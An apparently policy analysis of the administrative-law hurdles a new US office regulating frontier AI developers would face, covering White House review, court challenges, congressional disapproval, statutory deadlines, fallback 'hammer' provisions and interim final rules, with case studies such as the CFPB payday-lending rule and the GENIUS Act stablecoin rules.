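The Regulatory Flexibility Act requires an agency to do a full analysis of how a proposed rule would affect small businesses, non-profit organisations and local governments if the rule would have "a significant economic impact on a substantial number of small entities" (Federal Register, 2018). Otherwise, the agency certifies that the rule will not have such an effect and briefly explains why.

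The FRONTIER Act covers only large developers with revenue above $50 million, and the government's cut-off for a small software publisher is $47 million, so a certificate should be easy to defend for rules that apply only to these developers. It would be harder to defend for the rule that licenses independent verifiers, because some organisations that test AI models are small non-profits, and the rule would regulate them directly if they applied for a licence. Even five small verifiers could count as a substantial number, because they would make up much of the field.

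A new AI regulator would not have to convene small-business panels. Congress requires only the EPA, OSHA and the CFPB to use these panels to consult small companies before publishing a proposed rule.

### What Congress could waive

Congress could remove most of these steps in the law creating the agency. It exempted the 2022 cyber incident rule from the Paperwork Reduction Act's main approval requirements, and it could do the same for reports from AI developers. It could also exempt the first rules from the Regulatory Flexibility Act, but that would save little time on a rule for large companies.

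OIRA review and the requirement to repeal ten rules for each new one come from executive orders, which cannot override a statute. In 1986, a federal district court ruled that the Office of Management and Budget could not use its review to delay an EPA rule past a deadline set by Congress. An agency head may still wait for clearance and risk a lawsuit, because being fired is a greater threat than a court order to move faster.

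An express exemption from review would be clearer, but the government might now argue that it interferes with the president's control of the executive branch. *Slaughter* did not settle that question. A vague exemption would probably achieve little. Under Dodd-Frank, the CFPB's budget provisions do not imply any OMB jurisdiction over the bureau's operations, yet two of the bureau's documents were on OIRA's list in September 2026.

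Congress could also write a narrower exemption, like the TSA's for urgent security rules. For an AI office, waiving only the White House's review of the proposed rule might be a reasonable compromise. The public would see the proposal about two months earlier, other departments could send their objections during the comment period, and the White House would still review the final rule.

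## Lawsuits, congressional disapproval and changes of president

The agency can publish a final rule once the White House has cleared it, and opponents can usually sue after publication. Opponents sued over about one in five of the major rules issued from 1996 to early 2021. They can keep a rule from binding anyone without winning the case, because a judge may suspend the rule during the case or a new president may stop defending it. Congress can also cancel a recent rule by simple majority if the president agrees.

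### From filing to judgment

A company normally cannot sue over a rule until it appears in the Federal Register, though courts disagree about which step in the publication process counts. For example, the EPA finished its limits on greenhouse gases from oil and gas sites on December 2, 2023, but they did not appear in the Federal Register until March 8, 2024 (Revesz 2025, *New Challenges for Federal Regulations*).

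The statute that authorizes a rule determines where a lawsuit challenging it starts. Some statutes send challengers straight to a federal appeals court, often the D.C. Circuit in Washington. If the statute doesn't specify a court, challengers start before a single judge in a district court, and the loser can appeal.

Review is much quicker when a case goes directly to an appeals court. In the year to September 2025, the D.C. Circuit took a median of 17.1 months to decide agency cases that came to it directly, according to U.S. Courts' *Table B-4C*. The written arguments typically took seven months, the wait for a hearing another four and the opinion nearly six. For D.C. Circuit cases that began in a lower court, U.S. Courts' *Table B-4* gives a median of 36.1 months from the first filing to the decision on appeal. The appeal alone took about a year, so the district court stage added roughly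 two years.

The comparison is rough because the longer figure covers every kind of case, not just challenges to rules. But the extra stage adds little in a rule challenge. There is normally no trial, since the district judge reviews the record the agency compiled, and the appeals court then reviews the same record without deferring to that judge. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, appears faster still at 8.5 months for direct agency cases, but many of those are individual immigration cases, which rarely reach the D.C. Circuit.

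A company that cannot wait 17 months can ask for a stay under Section 705 of the APA, which lets a court postpone a rule's effective date until the case ends. According to *An Overlooked Footnote in Trump v. CASA* (2026), judges apply the same test as for a preliminary injunction. They consider whether the challenger is likely to win and would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, and they weigh the competing interests. AI developers would have a decent argument on harm, because a company cannot take back a trade secret it has published.

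The D.C. Circuit rarely grants stays against EPA rules or explains its decisions on them, according to Bloomberg Law's *D.C. Circuit's Opaque Approach on EPA Rules Perplexes Litigants* (2024). Other courts have been more willing to grant stays. In 2016 the Supreme Court suspended the Clean Power Plan, the EPA's main climate rule for power stations, before any court had ruled on whether it was lawful. The Court struck the plan down six years later, and it never took effect.

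### What happens when the agency loses

If the challenger wins, the court usually vacates the rule. Vacatur cancels the rule for everyone it covered, as the Congressional Research Service (2025) explains. An appeals court's order normally takes effect about seven weeks after the decision, once the time for requesting a rehearing has passed.

Sometimes the court sends the rule back for a better explanation but leaves it in force. This helps an agency that needs the rule, but it removes much of the pressure to fix the problem. Daugirdas (2005), in *Evaluating Remand Without Vacatur*, found that agencies generally respond slowly to these judgments and occasionally not at all. She also reports that, of the cases courts sent back in 1984 and 1985, agencies finished almost two-thirds within a year, but one in ten was still pending nearly five years later.

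After a district court sends a rule back to an agency, usually only the agency may appeal, not companies or advocacy groups, according to The Environmental Forum's *The Shadow Rule* (2025). A safety group that supported an AI rule could therefore lose it permanently if the government chose not to appeal.

Agencies have often rescued rules that lost in court. Jordan's *Ossification Revisited* (2000) followed all 61 rules that the D.C. Circuit sent back between 1985 and 1995. According to Yackee and Yackee's summary, agencies recovered at least part of what they wanted in all but five cases, often by explaining the rule more fully. Jordan used this to argue that courts obstruct rulemaking less than the ossification theory suggests. The study necessarily leaves out rules that agencies never attempted for fear of losing, and its results depend on agencies still wanting the rule when it came back.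 A new administration may prefer to let its opponents' rule fail.

Newer figures are less favourable to agencies. *Analyzing Major Rules in the Courts*, by Dimenstein, Goodson and Szeto, covers all 1,870 major rules issued from 1996 to the end of the first Trump administration. Challengers sued over 397 of them, and courts ruled on 320. Of those 320, 49% survived completely, and the rate fell from 63% for the Clinton administration's rules to 31% for Trump's. Republican and Democratic appointees upheld rules equally often, but judges appointed by Obama and Trump sided with agencies less often than those appointed by George H. W. Bush and Clinton.

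These averages combine agencies with very different records. Challengers sued over 76% of the EPA's major rules but only 18% of the health department's, many of which set payments. The EPA is again the closer match for a frontier AI rule. Courts upheld 36% of the challenged EPA rules in full. If AI rules were challenged and upheld at the same rates, somewhat under half of all AI rules would suffer at least a partial defeat. Counting partial defeats that left the rule in force as wins raises the EPA's success rate to just over 62%.

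Challengers have also become better at choosing their court. More than half of the challenges to Clinton's major rules began in the D.C. Circuit, compared with 12% for Trump's. Almost 40% of the challenges to Biden's began in the Fifth Circuit or one of its district courts. Some of those district courts have a single judge, so a plaintiff can know in advance who will hear the case. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit vacated several SEC rules (Ceresney, Riewe and Snyder, 2025, *Impact Of Successful Challenges To SEC's Rulemaking Ability*).

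### What the Supreme Court has changed since 2024

For 40 years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright* (2024), which requires judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. Congress can still give an agency discretion, but a court now decides how far that discretion extends. An AI office therefore could not count on courts to defer if it stretched an unclear definition. Legal scholars disagree about how much this will matter, since legal questions are often hard to separate from policy choices.

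In *Corner Post* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the general six-year limit for suing over a rule starts when the rule first injures the plaintiff, not when the agency publishes it. A company founded in 2035 could challenge a 2028 AI rule until 2041. Many statutes set their own short deadlines, such as the Clean Air Act's 60 days, and Congress could do the same for AI. But in *McLaughlin Chiropractic* (2025), the Court held that a defendant in a private lawsuit can usually dispute an agency's reading of a statute after such a deadline has passed, unless Congress clearly says otherwise.

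Under *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the SEC can no longer impose penalties for securities fraud through its own judges and has to seek them in federal court, where the defendant can have a jury. An AI office that used in-house judges to fine developers would probably face the same jury-trial objection.

In *Trump v. CASA* (June 2025), the Court also restricted judges, holding that district courts generally cannot issue injunctions that protect people who are not parties to the case. A footnote left open whether the APA lets courts set rules aside for everyone, and courts have continued to do so. Justice Kavanaugh called the preliminary version of this power "the functional equivalent of a universal injunction", as Just Security notes. Either way, the ruling would not help an AI office much, because the few developers covered by its rule could all join one lawsuit. An order limited to the plaintiffs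 would then suspend the rule for nearly the whole industry.

### The payday-lending rule

On October 5, 2017, the CFPB issued its rule on payday loans, which are small, expensive loans that borrowers repay when their wages arrive. The rule required lenders to check that borrowers could afford the loans and limited repeated attempts to withdraw money from a borrower's bank account. It formally took effect in January 2018, but lenders did not have to comply with the main provisions until August 2019.

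By then the bureau had a new acting director, appointed by President Trump, who disliked the rule. Two associations of lenders sued the bureau in a Texas district court in April 2018. The bureau joined them in asking the judge to suspend the compliance date, which he did that November. In 2020 the bureau repealed the affordability checks, leaving only the limits on withdrawals.

The judge upheld those limits in August 2021, but the Fifth Circuit vacated them in October 2022. It held that the bureau's funding from the Federal Reserve, which had let it hire so quickly in 2010, violated the Constitution. The Supreme Court reversed that decision, 7–2, on May 16, 2024. Lenders had to comply starting March 30, 2025, almost seven and a half years after the bureau issued the rule. Two days earlier, under another acting director, the bureau had announced that it would not prioritize enforcing the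 rule.

This is an extreme case, and the courts caused only part of the delay, since the bureau spent some of that time trying to undo its own rule. The most worrying lesson for an AI regulator is that the lenders won on appeal by challenging the agency's funding. A fee-funded AI office might now defend its funding with more confidence, but an unusual structure still gives challengers an extra ground for a lawsuit.

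### The climate-disclosure rule

On March 6, 2024, the SEC adopted a rule requiring public companies to disclose climate risks that matter to investors, and requiring many of the largest to report their greenhouse gas emissions. It had proposed the rule almost two years earlier. Opponents filed petitions in several appeals courts within days, and the Fifth Circuit temporarily suspended the rule on March 15. All the cases then went to the Eighth Circuit, chosen by the lottery that federal law requires when petitions reach several courts at once.

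On April 4 the SEC suspended the rule until the litigation ended. It maintained that the rule was lawful but wanted to spare companies the uncertainty. In March 2025, after the change of president, the commission voted to stop defending the rule. The lawsuit continued because a group of Democratic-led states had joined it to support the rule. In September 2025 the Eighth Circuit put the case on hold until the commission either reconsidered the rule or resumed defending it.

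No one had to comply with the rule in the 18 months between its adoption and that order, although no court had decided whether it was lawful. An agency that pauses its own rule early in a case loses little if it expects to win before the next election. The SEC's pause kept this rule from taking effect before the next administration abandoned it.

### What developers would probably argue

Developers would probably argue first that a rule goes beyond the statute. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court named in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear permission from Congress to claim sweeping new power. The government would reply that the doctrine applies to agencies that, in the Court's words, "discover in a long-extant statute an unheralded power". An AI office that a new act had told to regulate frontier models would hardly fit that description.

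A rule would be more likely to survive a lawsuit if it followed the statute closely. The July text of the FRONTIER Act calls for requirements on how test results affect a developer's decision to release a model. A rule on what the developer's published framework must explain would be fairly safe, but a rule that forbade release above a certain test score would be much easier to challenge. Developers might also argue that "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" is too vague a standard for Congress to delegate rulemaking power under. The Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to a telephone subsidy programme in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), and the bill's instruction to weigh benefits against risks would probably give the office enough guidance.

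Challengers would also argue that the office had reasoned badly. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court suspended an air-pollution rule because the agency had not adequately explained how the rule would work if some states dropped out. Justice Barrett, in dissent, pointed to places where the EPA had addressed the issue. An AI office would have to explain why it chose a particular test and what happens when a new model makes the test useless. The government could reply that courts defer most to agencies' predictions at the edge of scientific knowledge, as the Supreme Court held in a 1983 case about nuclear waste. That reply would be weaker if the office relied on secret evaluations that outsiders could not check.

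The outcome of the First Amendment argument is harder to predict. Courts readily allow laws that make companies disclose plain facts about their products, but they apply stricter scrutiny to laws that make them state opinions on disputed subjects. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit held that California had probably compelled such opinions, in violation of the First Amendment, by requiring social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and extremism. California dropped those requirements in a February 2025 settlement with the social network X.

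In December 2025 Musk's AI company, xAI, sued over a California law that makes developers publish a summary of their training data. It argued that the law compelled speech and took its trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued.

A dispute over California's climate laws suggests which disclosure rules courts may block. In November 2025 the Ninth Circuit suspended, pending appeal, a law requiring companies to report their financial risks from climate change, but left in place a law requiring large companies to report their emissions. One possible reason is that companies can measure their emissions but have to judge their risks. The order was brief, so it is weak evidence. An AI framework requires a good deal of judgement about catastrophic risks, so courts may treat it more like the suspended law.

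The government could reply that the developer writes its own framework and that many developers already publish one. It could also point to the strong public interest in preventing mass casualties. Confidential reports to the office would be easier to defend than public ones, because the company would not have to address the public. The office could write each requirement so that it works independently and say so in the rule, a technique that agencies used much more between 2023 and 2025. A court could then strike down one disclosure requirement and leave the rest in force.

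### Congressional disapproval

The Congressional Review Act lets Congress cancel a rule by a majority vote in each house, without the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate. The president must sign the resolution, or Congress must override a veto. In practice, disapproval works mainly after an election, when a new president and a supportive Congress can cancel the previous administration's late rules. The act's look-back period allows this by giving the next Congress a new chance to vote on rules that agencies submitted during roughly the last 60 working days of the previous Congress.

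For two decades, Congress rarely used the Congressional Review Act to overturn rules, but it then began using the act heavily. By December 2025 it had overturned 42 rules, and Trump had signed 38 of the resolutions, according to Ballotpedia's *Trump signs more Congressional Review Act resolutions in 2025* (2025). Of the 22 he signed that year, 13 overturned rules from the ordinary look-back period, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025*.

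Some of the other nine reached much further back. *Congressional Review Act Resolutions Signed in 2025* (Jones and Revesz, 2026) lists an April 2022 decision about managing land in Alaska. The agency had not treated it as a rule, but GAO later determined that it was one, which allowed Congress to vote on it. An AI office should probably send Congress its important guidance documents as well as its rules, so that the time limit for disapproval starts immediately.

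Congressional disapproval does more damage than losing in court, because the agency cannot issue a rule that is "substantially the same" unless Congress passes a new law allowing it. If the original statute required a rule, the agency gets another year to write one. An AI office whose safety-framework rule was disapproved would have to issue a new one that was different enough from the first but still covered all nine topics in the FRONTIER Act.

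### The freeze on inauguration day

A new president can stop or delay pending rules before Congress votes. On January 20, 2001, hours after George W. Bush's inauguration, his chief of staff ordered agencies to send no rule to the Federal Register without approval from a Bush appointee. Agencies also had to withdraw rules that were awaiting publication and postpone the effective dates of published rules that had not yet taken effect. The memorandum made exceptions for emergencies and for rules with deadlines set by statutes or courts (O'Connell 2007, *Political Cycles of Rulemaking*). It asked independent agencies to comply but did not require them to. Every president who has since taken over from the other party has ordered something similar.

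A rule that has already taken effect is much safer from a freeze, because a new administration ordinarily has to go through notice and comment to repeal it. The administration can still ask the court to pause any lawsuit while it reconsiders the rule, or decline to enforce the rule, as the CFPB did with payday lending.

### The safe window for a law passed in mid-2027

Suppose the president signs a frontier AI law on July 1, 2027. A new president will take office on January 20, 2029, because Trump cannot run again. Nobody can know the exact start of the look-back period in advance, since it depends on how many days Congress meets. In 2024 the earliest estimate was May 22, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2024 Regulatory Year in Review*. The official date turned out to be August 16. If Congress keeps a similar calendar in 2028, the important dates will be:

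| Date | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| May 22, 2028 | Cautious deadline for submitting a rule to Congress |
| August 16, 2028 | Start of the look-back period if the calendar matches 2024 |
| November 20, 2028 | Last day to publish a major rule that takes effect before the inauguration |
| December 20, 2028 | Last day to publish any other rule that takes effect before the inauguration |
| January 3, 2029 | The new Congress begins |
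| January 20, 2029 | The new president can order a freeze |

The cautious deadline gives the office just under 11 months. If it met the FRONTIER Act's 180-day limit, it would finish on December 28, 2027, with almost five months to spare. If it took the more usual 18 months from proposal to final rule, even a rule proposed the day after the signing would come out in January 2029, too late to avoid the risk of congressional disapproval or a freeze by a new president.

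Besides being published, a rule must be submitted to Congress, and the Senate counts it as submitted only when the chamber refers it to a committee. Long recesses can delay that step. OIRA cleared 17 significant final rules in April 2016, but the Obama administration did not finish submitting them properly until September 6. In April 2024 OIRA cleared 81, and the Biden administration had submitted them all by August 2. Revesz, who ran OIRA at the time, credits its work with the agencies for the faster submissions. He is judging his own work, but the dates support him.

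The office would therefore want White House clearance by the end of April 2028. If both White House reviews took the usual time, the office would have about five months left to hire staff, draft the proposal, take comments and answer them.

The window matters only if the next president and both houses of Congress want to cancel the rule. But since 1989, every new president has taken office with his party controlling, or nearly controlling, both houses. A president who shared the outgoing administration's views might keep the rule.

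Almost no timetable would let the administration that wrote the rule defend it in court until a decision. A direct challenge in the D.C. Circuit takes about 17 months, so a company would have to sue by mid-August 2027, six weeks after the law was signed, to get a decision before the inauguration. That administration could file its written arguments and perhaps argue the case, but the next president's lawyers would probably be in charge by the time the court ruled.

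## Deadlines set by Congress

An AI rule written at the usual pace could easily be unfinished at the next inauguration, so Congress may want to set the agency a deadline. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would set one of 180 days. Agencies miss most of these deadlines, and on average a rule with a deadline comes out only a few months sooner than one without. A few statutes have worked better by including a fallback requirement that takes effect automatically if the agency is late.

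### When an agency misses the date

An agency that misses a deadline normally keeps its power to act. In *Brock v. Pierce County* (1986), the Labor Department had taken longer than the 120 days Congress allowed to decide whether a county had misspent a grant, but the Supreme Court held that the department could still recover the money. Courts generally treat late rules the same way unless the statute specifies a different consequence, so a developer could not defeat an AI rule just because it was late.

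People harmed by the delay can sue under section 706(1) of the APA, which directs courts to compel action that an agency has unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed. They can sue only over a specific step that the law requires, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* (2018). The FRONTIER Act's three sets of regulations would be mandatory, so a court could order the Under Secretary to finish them. A court would probably refuse to order the optional rule that lets state attorneys general opt in to receiving reports. The D.C. Circuit rejected a similar claim about protecting river herring because the statute used the word "may".

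A plaintiff who wins a lawsuit over a missed deadline gets only a new deadline. The court cannot dictate what the rule contains, so a reluctant administration could comply by issuing a weak one.

Federal appeals courts disagree about whether they must order an agency to act when it misses a deadline set by Congress. In *Forest Guardians v. Babbitt* (1999), the Tenth Circuit held that they must. The Interior Department was late in designating protected habitat for the Rio Grande silvery minnow, an endangered fish, and blamed a backlog from a 13-month spending freeze that Congress had imposed. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, takes the same view as the Tenth. The D.C. Circuit weighs the missed deadline against other factors, including the agency's competing work. In *In re Barr Laboratories* (1991), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) admitted that it had repeatedly missed a 180-day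 limit for deciding on generic drugs. The court declined to order faster action because moving one company to the "head of the queue" would only have pushed the others back.

An AI safety group would therefore do better to sue in California than in Washington. It would first have to show that the delay injured the group or its members, which is difficult when the injury is a slightly higher chance of a future disaster. Developers could show an injury more easily, but few would sue to be regulated sooner.

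The FDA's food-safety rules show how long rulemaking can take even when Congress sets a deadline. A law signed in January 2011 required the FDA to propose some of the rules within a year. According to *The Lost World of Administrative Law* (Farber and O'Connell, 2014), OIRA held the drafts for a year and removed certain testing requirements, and the FDA published them exactly a year late. An advocacy group had sued in August 2012. In April 2013 a federal judge in California ordered the FDA to suggest new deadlines it would meet, and the first main rules became final in September 2015, three years after the lawsuit.

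### Where the saved time comes from

Congress sets deadlines for only about 8% of rulemakings, according to Gersen and O'Connell's *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (2008). The EPA has had by far the most deadlines, with more than 600 between 1987 and 2003. Many allow 12 to 24 months, roughly as long as an ordinary rule takes.

Gersen and O'Connell found that, other things being equal, agencies finished rules sooner when they had a deadline, but only by a few months. A simple comparison of rules with and without deadlines would make deadlines look useless, because Congress tends to set them for important rules, which are likely to be slow anyway. Agencies with deadlines were also more likely to issue interim final rules, so some of the time saved may come from putting off public comment.

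Some of the time a deadline saves on one rule is lost on others. Suppose an office can work on only one rule at a time, each takes six months, and it plans to finish rules A, B and C in months 6, 12 and 18. If Congress then sets a deadline for C and the office does it first, C arrives a year early, while A and B each arrive six months late. A study of C alone would find that the deadline saved a year, although the office finishes all three in month 18 either way. Gersen and O'Connell make the same point about real agencies, which move staff from work without a deadline to work with one.

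Congress may want agencies to postpone other work to meet its deadlines. But this would speed up rulemaking under the FRONTIER Act much less, because the Act would put three sets of rules and two reporting channels on the same schedule, and a new office would have little other work to postpone.

Haste can also lower the quality of a rule. The Cato Institute, which thinks agencies already regulate too readily, argues that their economic analysis gets worse when they write rules faster. Many judges excuse an agency that skipped a required procedure to meet a deadline, and some review its reasoning less strictly. In other settings, though, a deadline makes the agency more likely to lose in court, so an AI office could not count on leniency.

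### How often agencies are late

Scott Atherley estimated for the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, that federal agencies missed more than 1,400 rulemaking deadlines between 1995 and 2014 and met fewer than half. He blamed unrealistic dates and the lack of a penalty for missing them. In *Setting the Regulatory Agenda*, Bertelli and Doherty (2019) consider how the official in charge must choose which rules to finish, given the agency's capacity and what is politically feasible. In the extreme case, the official never issues the rule. Capacity would limit a new AI office more than politics at first, but that could easily reverse after an election.

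The Dodd-Frank Act put many agencies under deadlines at once, with roughly 400 rules to write. In mid-2013, three years after it became law, agencies had finished the rules for fewer than 40% of the deadlines that had passed, according to the law firm Davis Polk. That count seems to include rules finished late, so the share finished on time was probably lower. The Cato Institute lists 26 major Dodd-Frank rules finished by the end of 2012, but its list doesn't show whether they met their deadlines.

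### The cyber-incident reporting rule

The cyberattack-reporting rule that reached the White House in October 2026 implements the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which President Biden signed on March 15, 2022. The rule will require companies in critical sectors such as energy and health care to report serious cyberattacks within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours.

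Congress gave the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ample time, with two years to propose the rule and another 18 months after publishing the proposal to finish it, according to *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. CISA published the proposal in April 2024, a few weeks late. Many commenters asked CISA to cover fewer companies, reduce the burden and match the reporting rules of other federal agencies.

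CISA's final rule on reporting cyber incidents was due in October 2025. In August 2025, CISA moved its target to May 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Cyber Agency Pushes Data Breach Reporting Final Rule to 2026*, 2025). It then reopened the discussion with public meetings, which a lapse in the Department of Homeland Security's funding delayed until June. By July the target was September (Nextgov, *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September*, 2026). The White House was still reviewing the draft on November 10 (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026).

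If OIRA clears the rule in mid-December 2026, after a review of average length, and the rule then has to wait 60 days, it could take effect in late February 2027 at the earliest, nearly five years after the signing. CISA already existed in 2022 and was already running a voluntary reporting system, so start-up problems explain little of the delay.

The companies don't have to report incidents until the dates that CISA sets in the final rule. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report to it. So the companies that wanted a narrower rule had no reason to hurry CISA, and each postponement gave them another chance to argue for one.

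### The stablecoin rules

President Trump signed the GENIUS Act, which regulates stablecoins, on July 18, 2025. The act gave the Treasury and the banking regulators one year to write the rules and required notice and comment, which made an interim final rule difficult to justify. When the deadline passed on July 18, 2026, the main rule packages were all still proposals, according to The Block's *US regulators miss GENIUS Act's one-year deadline for final stablecoin rules* (2026).

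The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, was the quickest of the main regulators. It issued its proposal on February 25, 2026, seven months after the GENIUS Act was signed (see OCC's *GENIUS Act Regulations* (2026)), and its final rule on October 21, three months late. The process took 15 months, eight of them after the proposal, which is fast for a detailed rule about a new product. The OCC had a full staff, steady funding and White House support, and it left the money-laundering requirements for a separate rule. Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed proposes stablecoin rules under GENIUS Act* that the Federal Reserve did not publish even a proposal until late September.

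A second date in the act probably put more pressure on the regulators. The act takes effect on January 18, 2027, or 120 days after the banking regulators issue their final rules if that comes first, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *GENIUS Act Enacted* (2025). The regulators could not delay it past January 18 by issuing their rules late. The OCC's rule takes effect that same day, according to *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026).

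The OCC needed 15 months even with its resources, so 180 days looks unrealistic for an office that would start with no staff. The new office may need even longer than 15 months, since bank regulators could adapt the rules on reserves, audits and capital that they have written for decades.

### A required rule with no deadline

Dodd-Frank also required the CFPB to make lenders collect data on credit applications from small businesses, but set no deadline for the rule. In April 2011 the bureau told lenders that they need not collect the data until it had written the rule. It then spent years on other work, including the mortgage rules, which did have deadlines.

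A court can still act when a required rule has no deadline, but the agency has far more latitude. Judges ask whether the delay is unreasonable, and many stop tolerating it after two or three years, especially if people's health is at stake. In the 1980s the D.C. Circuit gave OSHA 30 days to propose a limit on a toxic gas after a three-year delay, but it excused a five-year delay by the Federal Communications Commission in a dispute about telephone charges. An AI safety rule should be closer to the toxic gas case, though the government would surely argue that the danger was speculative.

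In 2019 the California Reinvestment Coalition, an advocacy group, sued the CFPB over the missing small-business rule. The bureau settled in February 2020 and agreed to a court-supervised timetable. It proposed the rule in September 2021 and issued it on March 30, 2023, more than 12 years after Dodd-Frank became law. Lenders then challenged the rule, and the bureau postponed the compliance dates.

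The same agency, under the same act, finished its main mortgage rule in two and a half years. The deadline probably doesn't explain the whole ten-year difference. Congress probably set dates for the mortgage rules because it cared more about them, and the Federal Reserve had already proposed the main one. The bureau did move faster on the slower rule once it had a court-supervised timetable, but it still needed three years.

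### Default provisions

Lawyers call this kind of fallback a "hammer". It takes effect when the agency misses its deadline, so nobody has to sue. Two older laws show how much the choice of fallback matters.

#### Hazardous waste, 1984

In the early 1980s, companies could bury most hazardous waste untreated. In the Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984, Congress divided the waste into groups and set the EPA deadlines, from November 1986 to May 1990, for issuing standards on how to treat each group before disposal. If the EPA had set no standard for a waste by the last deadline, companies could no longer put that waste in the ground.

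Chemical companies would normally welcome a delayed rule, but because delay meant a ban, they had a strong interest in the EPA finishing on time. The EPA issued each main set of standards by its deadline, but it left some wastes under weaker temporary limits until 1990, and a court later struck down part of the last set.

The 1984 law set at least 44 deadlines for the EPA (Mastrodimos 2023), and most had no such consequence. One of these required rules on underground storage tanks by March 1985. The EPA missed it while the White House was reviewing the draft, and in the resulting lawsuit a court ruled in 1986 that the Office of Management and Budget could not hold a rule past a date set by Congress. Because the agency and the statute were the same in both cases, this comparison is better evidence that hammers work than most.

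#### Food labels, 1990

The Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990 required standard nutrition labels on most packaged food. It gave the FDA two years to finish the rules. If the agency missed that deadline, its proposed rules would become final.

This fallback was milder. The FDA published its final rules on January 6, 1993, about two months late, after a dispute between the health and agriculture departments that President George H. W. Bush had to settle. The proposals had technically become binding in the meantime, but the FDA replaced them before companies had to change their labels. Although the fallback did not get the final rules out on time, it limited what anyone could gain by dragging out the dispute, since the proposals would have become law anyway.

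The Congressional Research Service cites a case study of an agency facing a statutory hammer, a consequence that takes effect if the agency misses its deadline. In that case study, the agency neglected its other duties, left decisions to junior staff and arguably had too little time to settle some scientific questions. Congress has used hammers sparingly, so courts have said little about them.

### A fallback for AI safety frameworks

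Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, some developers would benefit if rules were late. Developers would have to publish safety frameworks on schedule even if the Under Secretary had not set minimum requirements, so a developer that expected strict requirements would be better off if they were never issued. A late licensing rule would also benefit the largest developers by postponing their duty to hire a verifier.

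Congress could reverse that incentive for the frameworks with a clause like this one, which borrows from both older laws:

> (1) If the Under Secretary has not issued final regulations on frontier AI frameworks within 18 months of enactment, the latest proposed regulations that were published before that deadline and address every topic listed in this section shall bind large frontier developers starting 90 days after the deadline. (2) If the Under Secretary has published no such proposal, then starting on the same day a large frontier developer may not release a new frontier model unless an independent assessor has confirmed in writing that the developer has published a framework covering every listed topic and is following it. (3) Final regulations issued later shall replace these requirements when they take effect.

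The first paragraph follows the food-labelling law. The second is a softer version of the waste ban, because a developer could comply without waiting for the government. The eighteen-month deadline is three months longer than the OCC needed, which leaves a little time to hire people.

If the president signed the law on July 1, 2027, the deadline would fall on January 1, 2029 and the fallback would start on April 1, ten weeks after a new president took office. The new president could not freeze the fallback, because the statute would impose the duty. Replacing the fallback would take a new final rule or an act of Congress, although the administration could decline to enforce it.

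An Under Secretary who disliked the law could exploit the clause by publishing a weak proposal that mentioned every topic and then letting the deadline pass. One who strongly favored the law could propose severe rules and never answer the comments. Congress could limit both abuses by letting a court review the proposal and its reasons as if it were a final rule. That would invite lawsuits, but developers would probably sue either way.

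The proposal might also be out of date by the time it became binding. If the office proposed a particular test in early 2028, models might pass it easily by April 2029, so a rule that set criteria for tests would be safer here than one that named a test.

A more practical weakness of the release ban is that it depends on having enough assessors. If only two or three organisations could do the work, the ban might stop new models for months and favour whichever company had booked first. The 1984 law addressed a similar shortage by letting the EPA postpone a ban for up to two years where there was not enough capacity to treat the waste. An AI law could allow a single extension of perhaps six months for the same reason, but a longer one would bring back the incentive to wait.

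Developers might also doubt that Congress would let a release ban take effect, and spend their effort lobbying for a postponement. I think the threat in paragraph 2 is mild enough to be believable only because a company could escape it by hiring an assessor.

A fallback on the frameworks would also draw staff away from the licensing rule for verifiers. That rule is longer and harder to write, so the office would have reason to finish the frameworks first. To prevent this, Congress could give the licensing rule its own fallback and a later deadline, perhaps 30 months after enactment.

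## Interim final rules

An interim final rule can help an agency meet its deadline, because the agency publishes binding text first and takes comments afterwards. This removes the proposal, one of the two White House reviews and the months spent answering comments before the rule takes effect. An AI office with a 180-day deadline would find this very attractive. It is doubtful that the office could legally do this under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, but Congress could settle the question with a short clause.

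### How the procedure works

The agency drafts the rule, sends it for White House review if it is significant, and publishes it with a request for comments. The rule usually takes effect immediately or soon after publication. The agency normally promises to answer the significant comments in a later final rule, which may keep, change or drop parts of the text.

An agency needs a legal basis for skipping the proposal. It can find good cause, rely on the APA's exemption for military and foreign affairs functions, or point to a statute that authorises interim rules.

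An agency that finds good cause can also skip the 60-day wait for major rules and the analyses that the Regulatory Flexibility Act and the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act require, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2025). White House review still applies. If that took the usual two and a half months, an office with a 180-day deadline would have about 105 days left to hire people and write the rule.

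### The test for good cause

The APA allows an agency to skip notice and comment when they are "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". The agency has to state this finding and the reasons for it in the rule. Judges decide whether the reasons are good enough, and they read the exception narrowly. The Justice Department's 1947 manual on the APA gives a typical example: an accident investigation shows that an air-safety rule must change without delay.

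Comments are "unnecessary" when the rule is too minor to interest the public or the agency has no choice about its content. An AI office could probably call comments unnecessary for a rule that only repeated the nine framework topics in the FRONTIER Act, but such a rule would add nothing to the statute.

The other two grounds overlap, and most lawsuits concern them. In 1995 the Ninth Circuit upheld emergency safety rules for air tours in Hawaii, issued after seven fatal helicopter accidents in nine months. The Supreme Court accepted an emergency vaccination rule for health workers during the COVID-19 pandemic. In both cases the agency could point to a specific danger that would grow while it waited for comments.

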